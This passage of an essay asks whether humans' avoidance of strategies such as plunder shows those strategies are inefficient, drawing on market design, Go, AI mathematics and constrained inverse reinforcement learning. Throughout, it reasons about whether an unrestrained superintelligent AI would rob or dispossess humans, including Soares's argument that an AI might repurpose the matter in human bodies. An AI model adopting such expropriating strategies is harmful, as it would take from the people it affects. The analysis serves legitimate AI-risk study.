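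Frazer's own example, incest, now looks weak. He was arguing against the anthropologist Edvard Westermarck, who thought that children who grow up together later feel indifference or aversion toward each other as sexual partners. According to *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, scholars have increasingly accepted Westermarck's view. If they are right, the law forbids something that most people do not want to do. The law still has a purpose, since *Characteristics and risk factors for sibling incest* describes abuse between siblings as a serious problem despite the taboo and the aversion. Lawmakers have good reason to forbid a grave harm even if only a small minority would commit it.

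Laws don't simply follow what most people approve of, either. Roth and Wang (2020), in *Popular repugnance contrasts with legal bans on controversial markets*, surveyed people in Germany, Spain, the Philippines and the United States about prostitution, surrogacy and international kidney exchange. Majorities in all four countries supported legal surrogacy and kidney exchange. Yet Germany and Spain ban both and allow prostitution, while the United States and the Philippines do the reverse.

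Even where Frazer is right about what tempts people, the tempting act may not be an efficient way to get what they want. A man who punches a stranger in a bar, for example, was inclined to do it but usually gains nothing. A list of human temptations would be useful to an unconstrained optimizer only if it knew which of them served its goal.

Crimes that people keep committing despite severe penalties are better evidence. If a crime is worthwhile to someone who expects a penalty, it must be worth even more to them without one. SIEPR reports that Roth contrasts drug dealing with murder for hire. Both carry severe penalties, but drug dealing is far more common. Its buyers and sellers do not see themselves as victims, so they have little reason to go to the police. The trade's survival suggests that it is worth the risk of prison for many dealers, although some may misjudge that risk.

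Part of the profit in an illegal trade comes from the ban, which keeps competitors out and prices up. If governments legalized the trade, prices would fall and many dealers would earn less. But if only one dealer were immune from punishment, that dealer would get the high price without the risk. So a strategy can work especially well for an agent without restraints because everyone else still has them.

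### Coordination

Some strategies would be worthwhile if enough people adopted them together, but nobody gains by going first. Roth describes this problem in the hiring of young gastroenterologists in the United States. Employers competed for candidates by making offers earlier and earlier, and demanded an answer before the candidates could compare alternatives. The national market broke up into local ones, and people ended up in worse matches than they could have had. A central clearinghouse, where everyone would apply and choose at the same time, could fix this. But an employer that waited for the clearinghouse while its rivals hired early would have found many of the best candidates gone.

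As a solution, Roth and Muriel Niederle proposed letting candidates who had accepted an early offer withdraw and enter the clearinghouse. Many gastroenterologists thought it unprofessional to begin a career by going back on an acceptance. Their four professional societies eventually concluded that the rule would remove the benefit of making early offers, so few candidates would need to withdraw, and few did. The clearinghouse had been a good idea all along, so its earlier absence was not evidence against it.

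Coordination problems can also stop people from doing harm. If 100 settlers each want land worth 10 that belongs to someone else, and a campaign to seize it all would cost 300, they could split the cost equally, and each would pay 3 and gain 7. But a settler who paid for the whole campaign would lose 290, and one who paid nothing while the others funded it would gain the full 10. Each would rather let the others pay, so the campaign may never happen, leaving the settlers to buy the land or do without.

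If a government then fights at the taxpayers' expense, each settler gains 10 and pays almost nothing. The settlers now favor the campaign even if it costs 1,500, more than all the land is worth to them, although neither the land nor their morals have changed.

Something like this may have happened in North America. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' summary of *Raid or Trade?*, a 1994 article by the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney, treaties between settlers and Native Americans were frequent and battles rare until about 1830, but warfare later became the main way of settling disputes. The journalist John Tierney, quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, summarizes the economists' explanation. Settlers at first had to fight for land themselves or rely on local militias, so they looked for peaceful solutions. The United States established a standing army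 during the Mexican War of the 1840s, and settlers began lobbying Washington to seize land for them. Over the next three decades battles outnumbered treaties, and after the army grew during the Civil War, treaties ceased.

The army is probably not the whole explanation. If warfare was already replacing treaties after 1830, the change began before the standing army existed, and the frontier was moving west at the same time. A treaty also does not show that the two sides bargained freely. *The elasticity of force*, a thesis on how the federal government acquired land from Native American tribes, examines how force affected treaty terms as well as the later move from purchase to seizure. Still, an observer in 1830 who looked back on four decades in which settlers mostly made deals might have concluded that conquest was not worthwhile, but within a lifetime the government had taken much of the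 remaining land by force.

Countries face coordination problems because they are not single agents. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* argues that even if invading the United Kingdom were in the interest of the United States, American leaders would have great difficulty persuading their own elites and population to go along. Some would refuse for moral reasons, and others because they expected to bear the burdens while someone else enjoyed the gains. The post also argues that few governments can plan over very long periods, so countries may also pass up conquests whose benefits would take centuries to arrive.

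### The reply that restraint pays

People who defend the inefficiency inference can argue that if competition weeds out bad business practices, it may also weed out bad norms and laws. A society that tolerates theft gives its members little reason to build anything valuable, so societies that punish theft grow richer, and others copy them or fall behind. On this account, a restraint that people experience as moral can have lasted because violating it does not pay. Barnett's argument that AIs will want to uphold property rights, including those of humans, relies on this kind of reasoning.

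Several of Roth's examples fit. In the early nineteenth century, many people found life insurance repugnant because it seemed to be a bet on somebody's death. Lawmakers responded with rules about who could benefit from a policy. Holmes wrote in a 1911 Supreme Court case that someone who insures a stranger's life has "a sinister counter interest" in that life coming to an end. The rules reduced a motive for murder and helped make an otherwise useful product acceptable. Roth also cites the economist Kaushik Basu on sexual harassment. If employers could write contracts that permitted it, workers who refused to sign would be at a disadvantage in the job market, even though nobody had forced them to sign. A ban protects them from that competition.

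Hirshleifer mentions a more sweeping claim by the economist Friedrich Hayek, that people had to unlearn the habit of sharing with needy neighbors before they could build a market economy that serves thousands of strangers. If he was right, people give up even generosity when its drawbacks become too great, and the norms that remain are worth keeping.

Repugnance often seems too erratic for long-run efficiency to explain. Laws make it a crime for a supplier to pay kickbacks to a company's purchasing agent, but an airline may reward business travelers with free flights for buying tickets with their employers' money. Dwarf tossing is illegal in many places, while wife carrying, in which large men race over obstacles with small women on their backs, has a world championship. Efficiency may explain some of these distinctions, but it would be surprising if it explained all of them. Sometimes a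 norm benefits people other than those it restrains. Insurance companies have opposed investors who buy life insurance policies from the terminally ill, and Roth suspects that moral objections help the companies recruit allies for a commercial cause.

A more important difficulty is that a norm can benefit a group even when each member would gain by breaking it. In a market of 100 equal traders, suppose anyone who cheats gains 4 but does 10 worth of damage to trust, shared equally by all the traders, including the cheat. If everyone cheats, each trader gains 4 and loses 10, so the rule against cheating is good for all of them. Yet a single cheat bears only 0.1 of the damage and comes out 3.9 ahead. Cheating is therefore inefficient for the group but efficient for each trader, and only a constraint prevents it.

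The reply is therefore strongest when the chooser bears most of the damage from its own conduct. If one trader grows until it does half of all the business in the market and bears half of the damage, it gains 4 and loses 5 from each act of cheating, so it has a selfish reason to be honest that the small traders lacked. This gives some reason to hope that a very powerful AI would respect rules out of self-interest, as long as the damage comes back to it. If the AI can rob people whose losses do not affect the rest of its business, it still gains 4 but loses nothing.

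## The view that humans have not found it, could not do it or were not trying

Conscience and law can explain why people don't use a strategy only if people know about it, could carry it out and want what it would bring. If any of these is missing, they won't use the strategy even if it is efficient and nobody would object. A trader who has never thought of a particular way to cheat, for example, won't use it whether or not a rule forbids it.

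### Lacking the means

Humans could gain by trading with ants for floor cleaning, but they have no way to propose the trade. Grace suspects that language is not the only obstacle, because an ant may also lack the concepts to understand a deal or the memory to keep a promise it made five minutes ago. Still, very little communication would be enough to start with. If people could tell the ants in a kitchen that they would get honey in the garden if they left and poison if they stayed, both sides would be better off. Farmers have used ants against crop pests since about 400 AD, which fits this explanation because ants hunt insects without instructions.

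An AI can talk to us, so it would not have this problem with humans. It might work out how to talk to ants too, and Grace wonders whether it would keep trading with them longer than with us.

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that one big reason humans have not wiped out cows is that nobody knows how to take cows apart and turn the material into something more useful than cows. He is replying to people who hope that a powerful AI would leave humans alone, who sometimes cite the survival of cows. An AI with more skill might be able to get more use out of the matter in a human body than out of the living human.

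Unused strategies may include ways to cooperate as well as ways to destroy, and lack of skill also limits what people with harmful aims can do. But a strategy that nobody can carry out is not necessarily efficient. Rebuilding a cow might take more energy and effort than the result was worth, and some of Soares's critics doubt that any amount of intelligence would make such rebuilding possible.

### Not really trying

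People neglect some strategies that need no special skill. In *Humans are not automatically strategic*, Salamon (2010) imagines a person who wants only to be a great comedian and prepares by watching reruns of the cartoon *Garfield and Friends*. Salamon compares such behavior to an eight-year-old's failure on a calculus test. Most possible answers are wrong and nothing guides the child to the right ones, which explains the failure without supposing a fear of success. Most ways of pursuing a goal are ineffective too, and Salamon thinks that neither evolution nor culture has pushed people hard enough toward the few that work.

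Someone serious about a goal would ask what success looks like, find out how others had achieved it, test several methods and put most of their effort into the best one. According to Salamon, people rarely do this without being prompted. They train for a long time "to make money" without first spending a few hours comparing salaries, or type with two fingers for hours a day without ever trying a typing tutor. An observer who applied the inefficiency inference to these typists would wrongly conclude that learning to type properly isn't worth the time.

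The steps on Salamon's list are standard advice in business and sports, and many organizations pay people to follow them. A bank's trading desk has probably compared its options more carefully than a two-finger typist has. Lack of trying therefore explains private habits better than it explains the conduct of governments and large companies, at least when they badly want the goal.

### Where people would have noticed

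Eliezer Yudkowsky's more general way to judge whether people would already have found a good strategy is to ask what they are competing for. He distinguishes three properties of markets and other social systems.

Economists call a market price *efficient* if nobody can predict which way it will move on average. (This differs from an efficient strategy as defined earlier.) If a share were clearly too cheap, thousands of investors would buy it until it no longer was. This kind of efficiency depends on who is making the predictions. Economists don't claim that a superintelligence couldn't predict today's stock prices better than the market does.

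In an *inexploitable* market, prices may be wrong, but nobody can make money from knowing it. In Yudkowsky's example, a town has 10,000 houses for sale and 20,000 buyers who wrongly believe that prices can only go up. They bid against one another until half of them give up. Another 10,000 investors can see that prices will fall, but they can't bet against a particular house, so they can only decline to buy it, which doesn't bring its price down.

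A system is *adequate* if it takes the cheap opportunities to do some particular kind of good, such as curing a disease. Medical research can be inadequate even when everyone in it works hard. Suppose researchers look for projects that will get them cited, and funders for projects that will bring them prestige. Nobody will then test a cheap, useful treatment that offers neither. One altruistic researcher could not fix this, because no funder would pay, and one altruistic funder would struggle to find a qualified researcher.

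Yudkowsky's wife had severe winter depression, and the standard treatment, half an hour a day in front of a bright lamp, did not help. He searched for a study of much more light, found none, and put up about 130 LED bulbs in their apartment. Her depression mostly went away. One patient is weak evidence that the treatment works in general, but it was cheap to try, and the lack of published trials was a poor reason not to.

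The same project includes an example of the opposite. Yudkowsky first ordered the cheapest bulbs he could find, from Hong Kong, in case American shops were overcharging. They were dim and had poor color, so he bought the more expensive ones. Many people try to make money by selling good bulbs cheaply, but few build a career on testing unusual amounts of light.

Non-adoption is therefore the best evidence against a strategy when it would use means people already have to get something they already compete for, such as money or power. Plunder is an example. Rulers have always wanted wealth and known how to rob, so ignorance is a poor explanation for why the strong leave the weak alone. Ignorance is a better explanation when a strategy depends on a specific method nobody has thought of, or serves a goal few people pursue. An AI that wanted paperclips would be looking for strategies hardly anyone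 had looked for, but it would probably also want money, which many people already compete for.

Yudkowsky warns that it is easy to invent a story about why everyone else has missed something. People who laugh at the stupidity of hedge fund managers still can't double their money by trading the shares of large American companies.

### Why evolution has not done it already

*The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) introduced the question of why we have not already evolved to have a given biological enhancement. It gives three kinds of answer: *changed tradeoffs*, *value discordance* (evolution favored reproduction over other things people want) and *evolutionary restrictions* (evolution lacked the means). Bostrom and colleagues later divided evolutionary restrictions into things evolution could never make, improvements it could not reach by small steps, and improvements that have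 not had time to spread.

*The Evolutionary Heuristic and Rationality Techniques* applies the question to ways of thinking. The question can also apply to strategies, with human practice in place of evolution.

| Answer | Example from the body | Counterpart in human behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Changed tradeoffs | We crave high-calorie food because food used to be scarce | The strategy did not pay when people formed their habits, but it would now |
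| Value discordance | We have no natural off-switch for fertility, though many people want one | The strategy serves a goal that few people have |
| Could never make it | No animal has a titanium skeleton | People lack the means, as with ants |
| Could not reach it by small steps | We still have an appendix | Half-measures do worse than current practice, so people who try them give up |
| Not enough time | Only about 35% of adults can digest milk sugar | The strategy works but is too new to have spread |

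The appendix shows how a gradual process can get stuck. The organ is easily infected, and before surgery and antibiotics the infection was often fatal. But a smaller appendix is even more likely to become infected, so evolution could not remove it by shrinking it a little at a time, while a surgeon can remove it all at once.

People can also plan, so they should be less likely than evolution to miss a strategy that requires several steps at once. But like Alchian's grasshopper, they still get stuck if each step has to leave them better off. For example, a company may be unable to switch to a better way of working if the first two years of the change would bankrupt it.

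Some of the biological cases are better classed as restraint. Peacocks might do better as a species with shorter tails, but a single peacock with a short tail would not find a mate, which is a coordination problem like the one among employers hiring gastroenterologists. Anyone who answers that the tradeoffs have changed also accepts that the strategy used to be inefficient, so the defenders of the inefficiency inference were right about the past.

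Bostrom and colleagues add a check that works equally well for strategies. Evolution could not make titanium, which explains why bones are not made of it, but not why bones are no stronger, if evolution could have strengthened them with something else. No human can read 10,000 company reports in an afternoon, but if 50 analysts could get the same result in a month, inability does not explain why nobody has done it.

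Lack of time better explains why evolution has not adopted a strategy than why people have not. A mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes about 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it. A new idea took about a year to spread among professional players of the board game Go.

### A move that Go teachers forbade

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. No legal move is immoral, and professionals make their living by winning. If they don't play a move, they either think it is bad or haven't considered it.

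Go players often begin by placing a stone on a corner's 4-4 point, four lines in from each edge. The opponent can invade at the 3-3 point. This usually wins the corner but gives the first player a strong position facing the rest of the board, which professionals thought was worth far more than the corner early in the game. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Go's 'SamSam'*, many teachers forbade the move. At least one professional, Yamabe, had tried it at move 12 of a game in Japan's Tengen tournament, but it did not catch on.

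Then AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, began to play the early invasion. The professional Michael Redmond, quoted by the American Go Association, said that AlphaGo used it in only two games of a 60-game series, but that this was shocking because professionals knew the move was supposed to be bad. In a later series of 50 games, the program used it about 40 times. Another American Go Association article reported that any strong player would have laughed at the move a year earlier, but that top professionals were now playing it, including Ke Jie, whom many considered the best in the world. DeepMind (2017) quoted another champion, Zhou Ruiyang, as saying that "no move is impossible to play anymore".

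Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, measured how far professional Go players' moves fell short of those chosen by a superhuman program, KataGo. They analyzed 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For each position, KataGo chose its own move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the human's. The human move's quality score was 100% minus the difference. If KataGo estimated a 52% chance of winning after its own move and 49% after the human's, the human's move scored 97%.

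The scores barely improved between 1950 and 2016, when AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and then rose sharply. Professionals had competed for 66 years without getting much better at the opening, although the later improvement shows that they could have.

Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that led to a sequence not found in any earlier game in the database. Before 2016, these novel moves were on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11, so the gap shrank to 0.09. These differences are small for a single move, but each player makes about 30 of the first 60 moves.

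The earlier gap supports the inefficiency inference. Before AlphaGo, a professional who distrusted unfamiliar moves was right on average. But that average came from the new moves humans happened to try. It was weak evidence about the best moves they had not tried, and a strong program does not choose its new moves at random.

To test whether players had only memorized the programs' moves, Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves still showed a similar improvement. Play also improved after move 20, when almost every game has reached a position no professional has faced. Shin and colleagues leave open whether trying new moves caused the better play. KataGo's ratings may be biased toward the style of the programs that players now study, but KataGo is much stronger than any human, so its ratings are good evidence of which moves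 are better.

### Problems that mathematicians could not solve

Mathematics offers a larger and more recent test. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reported in December that AIs, or humans with heavy AI assistance, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months, which has no precedent in the history of science. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers.

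Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* asks how hard humans had tried to solve the problems behind earlier AI results. They must have tried very hard to solve the famous ones. One was a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, which an OpenAI model refuted in May 2026. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes it as simple to explain and mathematically deep. Less famous problems are harder to judge. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, reports that OpenAI picked ten problems whose main result had seen no progress for at least a decade and spent less than $2,000 on each. The lack of progress may mean that many people tried and failed, or that few people tried.

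Some of the solutions used tools that humans already had. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favorite trick, replacing one kind of geometric object with another, that had worked surprisingly well in several places. OpenAI's model used it on two problems that, in Sauer's words, "could not be farther apart". Mathematicians knew the trick but had not tried it on these problems. Strategies could likewise go unused if the people who know a method and the people who need it work in different fields.

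The model's success also did not come mainly from finding single counterexamples, which a machine might do by trying many cases. In October 2026 OpenAI published the model's full or partial solutions to 372 problems, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts only 78 of them, or 21%, as counterexamples.

But mathematicians wanted to solve these problems and failed, so the results are evidence about how much capable people can miss, rather than about what they choose not to use. The early 3-3 invasion is closer to an unused strategy in the ordinary sense, since players knew about it and rejected it.

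A conjecture is also a better target than most strategies, because a proof and a disproof both count as success. A search for a more profitable alternative to trade may fail because none exists. Even in mathematics, the models have often failed. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems, so the 372 are about 9% of them.

In Go and mathematics, unlike most other fields, a program can also find out quickly whether an idea works. It can play millions of games against itself, and proof-checking software can verify a formal proof without waiting for an expert. Suppose one idea in a thousand works and nobody can tell in advance which one. At one second per check, a program can test them all in about 17 minutes. If each test is a six-month trial and a laboratory can run 20 at a time, testing them all takes 25 years. An AI with better judgment might narrow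 the thousand to a hundred, but testing those would still take two and a half years.

Social strategies are even harder to test, because people react. A Go program that loses can start again from an empty board, but a government that tries a new way of taking its neighbors' wealth and fails will face neighbors who are better armed and less trusting the next time.

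## What can be inferred from a choice nobody makes

Someone who thinks plunder is inefficient and someone who thinks law and conscience prevent it may agree on how rare it is, but they disagree about how much its rarity proves. The answer depends on how often people would refrain from plunder if it did pay, which neither of them has observed.

### How far non-adoption should move an estimate

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise an estimate in light of evidence. The new odds that a claim is true equal the old odds multiplied by the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Here the claim is that a strategy is efficient, leaving aside penalties and scruples, and the evidence is that people avoid it.

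In a hypothetical set of 200 strategies, 100 are useful and 100 are useless. People leave 98 of the useless ones unused and adopt the other two by mistake or as an experiment. If nothing restrains them, they leave only 10 of the useful ones unused. The chance that an unused strategy is useful is then 10 in 108, or about 9%, compared with 50% for the whole set, so inferring that an unused strategy is inefficient works well.

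Now suppose a strong taboo makes people avoid 90% of the strategies that work. They leave 188 strategies unused, and 90 of those work, so the chance that an unused strategy works is about 48%, almost where it started. Someone who cannot tell whether the taboo is strong or absent, and thinks both are equally likely, should expect people to avoid 50% of the strategies that work, and so should estimate the chance at 34%.

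Ignorance weakens the evidence even more than a taboo does. People who have never heard of a strategy will not use it whether or not it works, so their behavior should not change any estimate of how well it works.

A long record of societies avoiding a strategy is weaker evidence against it when those societies have the taboo. If two societies without the taboo independently shun a strategy, the chance that it is beneficial drops to about 1%. If five societies with the taboo shun it, the chance is still about 40%, and higher if they took the taboo from one another, because their choices are then not independent evidence.

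The starting odds matter too. Suppose an analyst thinks that only one harmful strategy in ten benefits its user. After seeing people shun a strategy under a strong taboo, the analyst will put the chance that it does so at about 9%. This matches the figure in the case without restraint, but almost all of it comes from the analyst's initial opinion, so human behavior is the wrong evidence to cite for it.

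### Why behavior does not reveal the payoff

In the earlier example of trade and seizure, a chooser deterred by a penalty and one who simply gained more from trade acted alike while the penalty lasted.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, try to infer an agent's payoffs from its behavior, and they face a general form of this problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the task "ill-posed" because many sets of payoffs can lead to the same behavior. In the extreme case, an agent that gets zero from everything has no reason to prefer any action, so payoffs of zero are consistent with whatever it does. More observations of the same kind do not help. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that if two sets of payoffs produce identical data, no statistical method can use those data to tell them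 apart.

Constraints also make it harder to infer payoffs from behavior. In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) proved that under fairly mild conditions, an agent that obeys a constraint behaves exactly like an unconstrained agent with a lower payoff from the restricted action. How much lower depends on the constraint's shadow price.

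In one example, an agent chooses repeatedly between an action that pays 0 and one that pays 2, but a rule allows the second at most 75% of the time. The agent favors the better action without always choosing it. Without the rule, its odds of choosing the second action would be *e* (about 2.72) raised to the difference in payoffs, which is *e*², or about 7.4 to 1. It would then choose the second action 88% of the time. With the rule, it chooses that action 75% of the time.

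An observer who does not know about the rule sees odds of 3 to 1 and infers that the payoffs differ by 1.1, since *e* to the power of 1.1 is about 3. This estimate fits the behavior perfectly, but if someone abolishes the rule, the agent will move to 88%, while the observer will expect it to stay at 75%. The 0.9 missing from the estimate is the shadow price in the economists' narrower sense.

If the second action is worth 10 instead of 2, the agent still chooses it 75% of the time, and the observer still infers a difference of 1.1. Without the rule, the agent would choose it almost every time. Once a constraint binds, behavior no longer shows how much the chooser is giving up. A strategy that people avoid because of a taboo could be slightly or enormously better than what they do now.

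Lack of knowledge can also look like a low payoff. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes, notes that choices reveal payoffs only relative to the options and information people had. If a model leaves these out, their effects will show up in its estimates of what people like. For example, a commuter who never crosses a certain bridge may dislike it, may not know that it has reopened, or may drive a truck that is too heavy for it. A model that includes only travel times and tolls would attribute the commuter's behavior to taste in all three cases.

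### Inferring a constraint from missing behavior

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the problem by assuming that the observer already knows the payoffs. Only the constraints are then unknown, and the observer can look for them in the gap between what people would do if they were free and what they actually do. The method works as follows:

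1. State what each possible path is worth to an agent for whom nothing is off limits.
2. Calculate how often such an agent would take each path. The probability is proportional to *e* raised to the path's payoff, so good paths are common but poor ones still occur.
3. Consider every candidate constraint that none of the observed people broke, and pick the one that rules out the largest share of the expected paths.
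4. Add that constraint, recalculate, and repeat until another constraint would barely improve the fit.

Suppose 80% of unrestricted walkers would cut across a lawn, but ten people in a row walk around it. If nothing kept them off the grass, the chance of this would be 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in 10 million. A rule against walking on the lawn would make all ten detours certain, so they are strong evidence of a rule. If only 1% of unrestricted walkers would go past the pond, the chance that ten people would all stay away from it is about 90% even without a rule, so their absence is almost no evidence of a rule.

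Without a stopping point in the last step, the method would choose the same explanation every time, that everything nobody did is forbidden, because that explanation always fits best.

Scobee and Sastry first tested the method on a simulated 9-by-9 grid, where agents had to get from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right by a short route. From 100 simulated journeys, the method correctly found restrictions on places, moves and a type of terrain. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading right would hardly ever make that move even if it were allowed.

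Scobee and Sastry then used recordings of 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into one-foot squares and estimated the walkers' payoffs from separate walks across the same space without the obstacle. The method found the obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and marked three empty ones. A lower threshold for adding constraints would have found more of the obstacle but might also have added more false constraints.

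The result is encouraging, but the task was much easier than judging human strategies. Scobee and Sastry had recordings of people walking without the obstacle, whereas nobody has a recording of modern states or companies without law and conscience. The method also requires that no one in the data broke the constraint, so a single thief among a million honest traders would prevent it from inferring a law against stealing.

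### When a constraint can be identified

Later researchers made the method more flexible, but most of them still assumed that the payoffs were known. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that different combinations of payoffs and constraints can explain the same behavior, and that algorithms in the field therefore treat the payoffs as observable. Testing is difficult for a similar reason. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that nobody knows exactly which constraints human drivers obey, so real driving data cannot show whether an algorithm has found the right ones. They instead trained agents to obey artificial constraints, so they knew the right answer in advance.

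*Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a rule for interpreting an unused course of action. If it would yield more than what the expert does, it must break a constraint, since otherwise the expert would have chosen it; if it would yield less, that alone explains why it goes unused. For example, if trade yields 10, we would infer a constraint on seizure if seizure yields 14, but not if it yields 7. The analyst therefore has to know how the yields compare before applying the rule.

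The rule also assumes an expert who overlooks nothing. In 2010, professional Go players avoided the early 3-3 invasion because they misjudged it. Someone who knew how good the move was and applied the rule would have wrongly concluded that it was illegal.

*Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives more exact conditions for success. It considers two robots carrying furniture together when only one knows about an obstacle. The other robot can work out where the obstacle is from the way its partner swerves, but only if the obstacle is actually changing the partner's path and the second robot knows where the partner would have gone without it. If the obstacle's size and shape are known and a few technical conditions hold, exactly one position explains the swerve.

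Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) come closest to the reasoning that critics of the inefficiency inference use. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, they use a computer to generate behavior that resembles the experts' but would earn a higher reward, and treat the fact that experts never do it as a sign that it is off limits. This means they don't have to observe anyone breaking a rule, which could be dangerous with real machines. But the main version of the method requires the rewards to be known, because otherwise it could not identify which generated behavior was better.

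Even if we locate a constraint correctly, it could be of more than one kind. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare a penalty with an outright prohibition. Suppose a path through a danger zone gives a reward of 2, a detour gives 1, and the expert takes the detour. A prohibition on entering the zone would explain this choice, and so would a penalty of 1.5, which would reduce the reward for the dangerous path to 0.5. If the rewards change to 2.5 for the dangerous path and 0.5 for the detour, an agent that faces the penalty takes the dangerous path for a net reward of 1, while an agent that obeys the prohibition still takes the detour.

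Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in four simulated grids. When they transferred what an algorithm had learned to new grids where reaching the goal earned a larger reward, agents with learned penalties entered forbidden areas, while those with learned prohibitions stayed out. Among humans, a fine works like a penalty, and a firm moral conviction is closer to a prohibition. People who avoid a strategy now may be under either, so we cannot infer from their behavior what they would do if the strategy became ten times as profitable.

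How far people stay from a forbidden act also depends on their abilities. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that constraint inference tends to recover both the forbidden region and the situations from which the agent could no longer avoid entering it, such as driving toward a wall too fast to stop. A car with good brakes can safely get closer to the wall than one with bad brakes. Likewise, some of what humans avoid may be harmless in itself but too risky given human reflexes and foresight, and a more skilled agent could do it without breaking any rule.

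All of these methods need an estimate of the payoff that does not come from the behavior they are used to explain. In the argument about AI, the payoff is what people disagree about. A defender of the inefficiency inference would enter 7 for seizure and find no constraint, while a critic would enter 14 and find one, so the mathematics would seem to support both.

### Observations that can break the tie

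Better evidence has to come from situations where the two explanations predict different behavior. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes an algorithm that creates such situations for machines. It chooses starting points and goals likely to make the demonstrator pass along the edge of the forbidden region, where the constraint has the clearest effect. Historians cannot create such situations, but they can look for times and places where a restraint was weaker or the temptation stronger.

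| What to look at | If the strategy pays | If it does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| The end of a ban | People take it up | Hardly anyone does |
| People who break the ban | They do better than similar people who obey, apart from any punishment | They do worse even when nobody punishes them |
| The cost of enforcement | Violations rise when enforcement weakens | Violations stay rare with little enforcement |
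| People with fewer scruples or weaker penalties | They use the strategy more than others do | They abstain too |

Lifting a ban is like running the obstacle experiment in reverse. If people quickly adopt the strategy and stay with it, the ban was probably binding. If they don't, another restraint may remain, as in the earlier example of a penalty that overlapped with a scruple, or people may need years to learn how to use the strategy or to find partners. Rapid adoption can also mislead, since legislators often lift a ban because demand has grown, so the strategy may be worthwhile now even if it wasn't when the ban began. It helps to compare places that lifted the same ban at different times for reasons unrelated to demand.

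Violations of a taboo can be much more informative than obedience. Under the strong taboo, people use 10 of the 100 useful strategies and 2 of the 100 useless ones, so a strategy they use despite the taboo has a 10 in 12, or 83%, chance of being useful. That is 33 points above the initial estimate of 50%, whereas learning that people obeyed the taboo lowered the estimate by only two points, to 48%.

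It is harder to find out how the violators fared. Suppose 100 people smuggle goods, 80 of them make money quietly and 20 end up in court. A researcher who relies on court records will see only failures. Even those failures may be weak evidence about efficiency, because a smuggler ruined by a fine might have done very well without it. Violators also differ from other people. If most of them are desperate, their poor results may be due more to their circumstances than to the strategy. If only the most skilled dare to try, other people may not be able to match their good results.

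An observer can estimate the shadow price from how people respond to changes in enforcement. If people keep seizing when the expected penalty is 3 but stop when it rises to 5, then seizure, before the penalty, must be better for them than trade by between 3 and 5. Watching them at only one penalty level would not give both bounds. The estimate applies only to people whose behavior changed, and only if nothing else changed at the same time.

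The amount a government spends on enforcing a ban is a weaker sign of how much people could gain by breaking it. Even if laws forbid what tempts people, as Frazer argued, governments also spend according to how much harm an act does and how much voters fear it. A city may spend a great deal to prevent vandalism, although vandals gain nothing they could sell. A ban that costs almost nothing to enforce may concern something that nobody wants to do, or something very profitable that nearly everyone considers wrong.

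People with fewer restraints resemble an unconstrained optimizer more than the average person does, so their behavior is the most direct evidence about it. Suppose we estimate a 48% chance that a strategy works after accounting for a taboo against it, and then find a group that doesn't share the taboo but also avoids the strategy. If its members would avoid a strategy that works only 10% of the time, the estimate falls to about 9%. Evidence from two groups that share the taboo would have lowered it far less.

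Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) used a similar comparison in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, although their groups differed in their goals rather than their constraints. One kind of simulated traveler liked grass and the other liked rocks. Neither entered the water, and the algorithm correctly inferred that water was off limits to both. In 50 repeated runs, it found about 95% of the forbidden squares on average. It also marked some ordinary squares as forbidden because they were on neither group's way. Two groups with different goals can therefore avoid the same thing without any constraint, because it is no use to either of them. Shah and colleagues also warn that with a badly chosen threshold, the algorithm can mark squares as forbidden that travelers merely dislike.

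People who seem unrestrained may also face restraints that are harder to see. A ruler who is above the law at home can still fear an alliance of neighboring states, and a company in a country with weak courts may depend on customers in a country with strict ones. Others may lack the means. A con artist without scruples will still not commit a fraud that takes ten years of accounting training.

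## Evidence from economics: slavery, kidney sales, migration and betting

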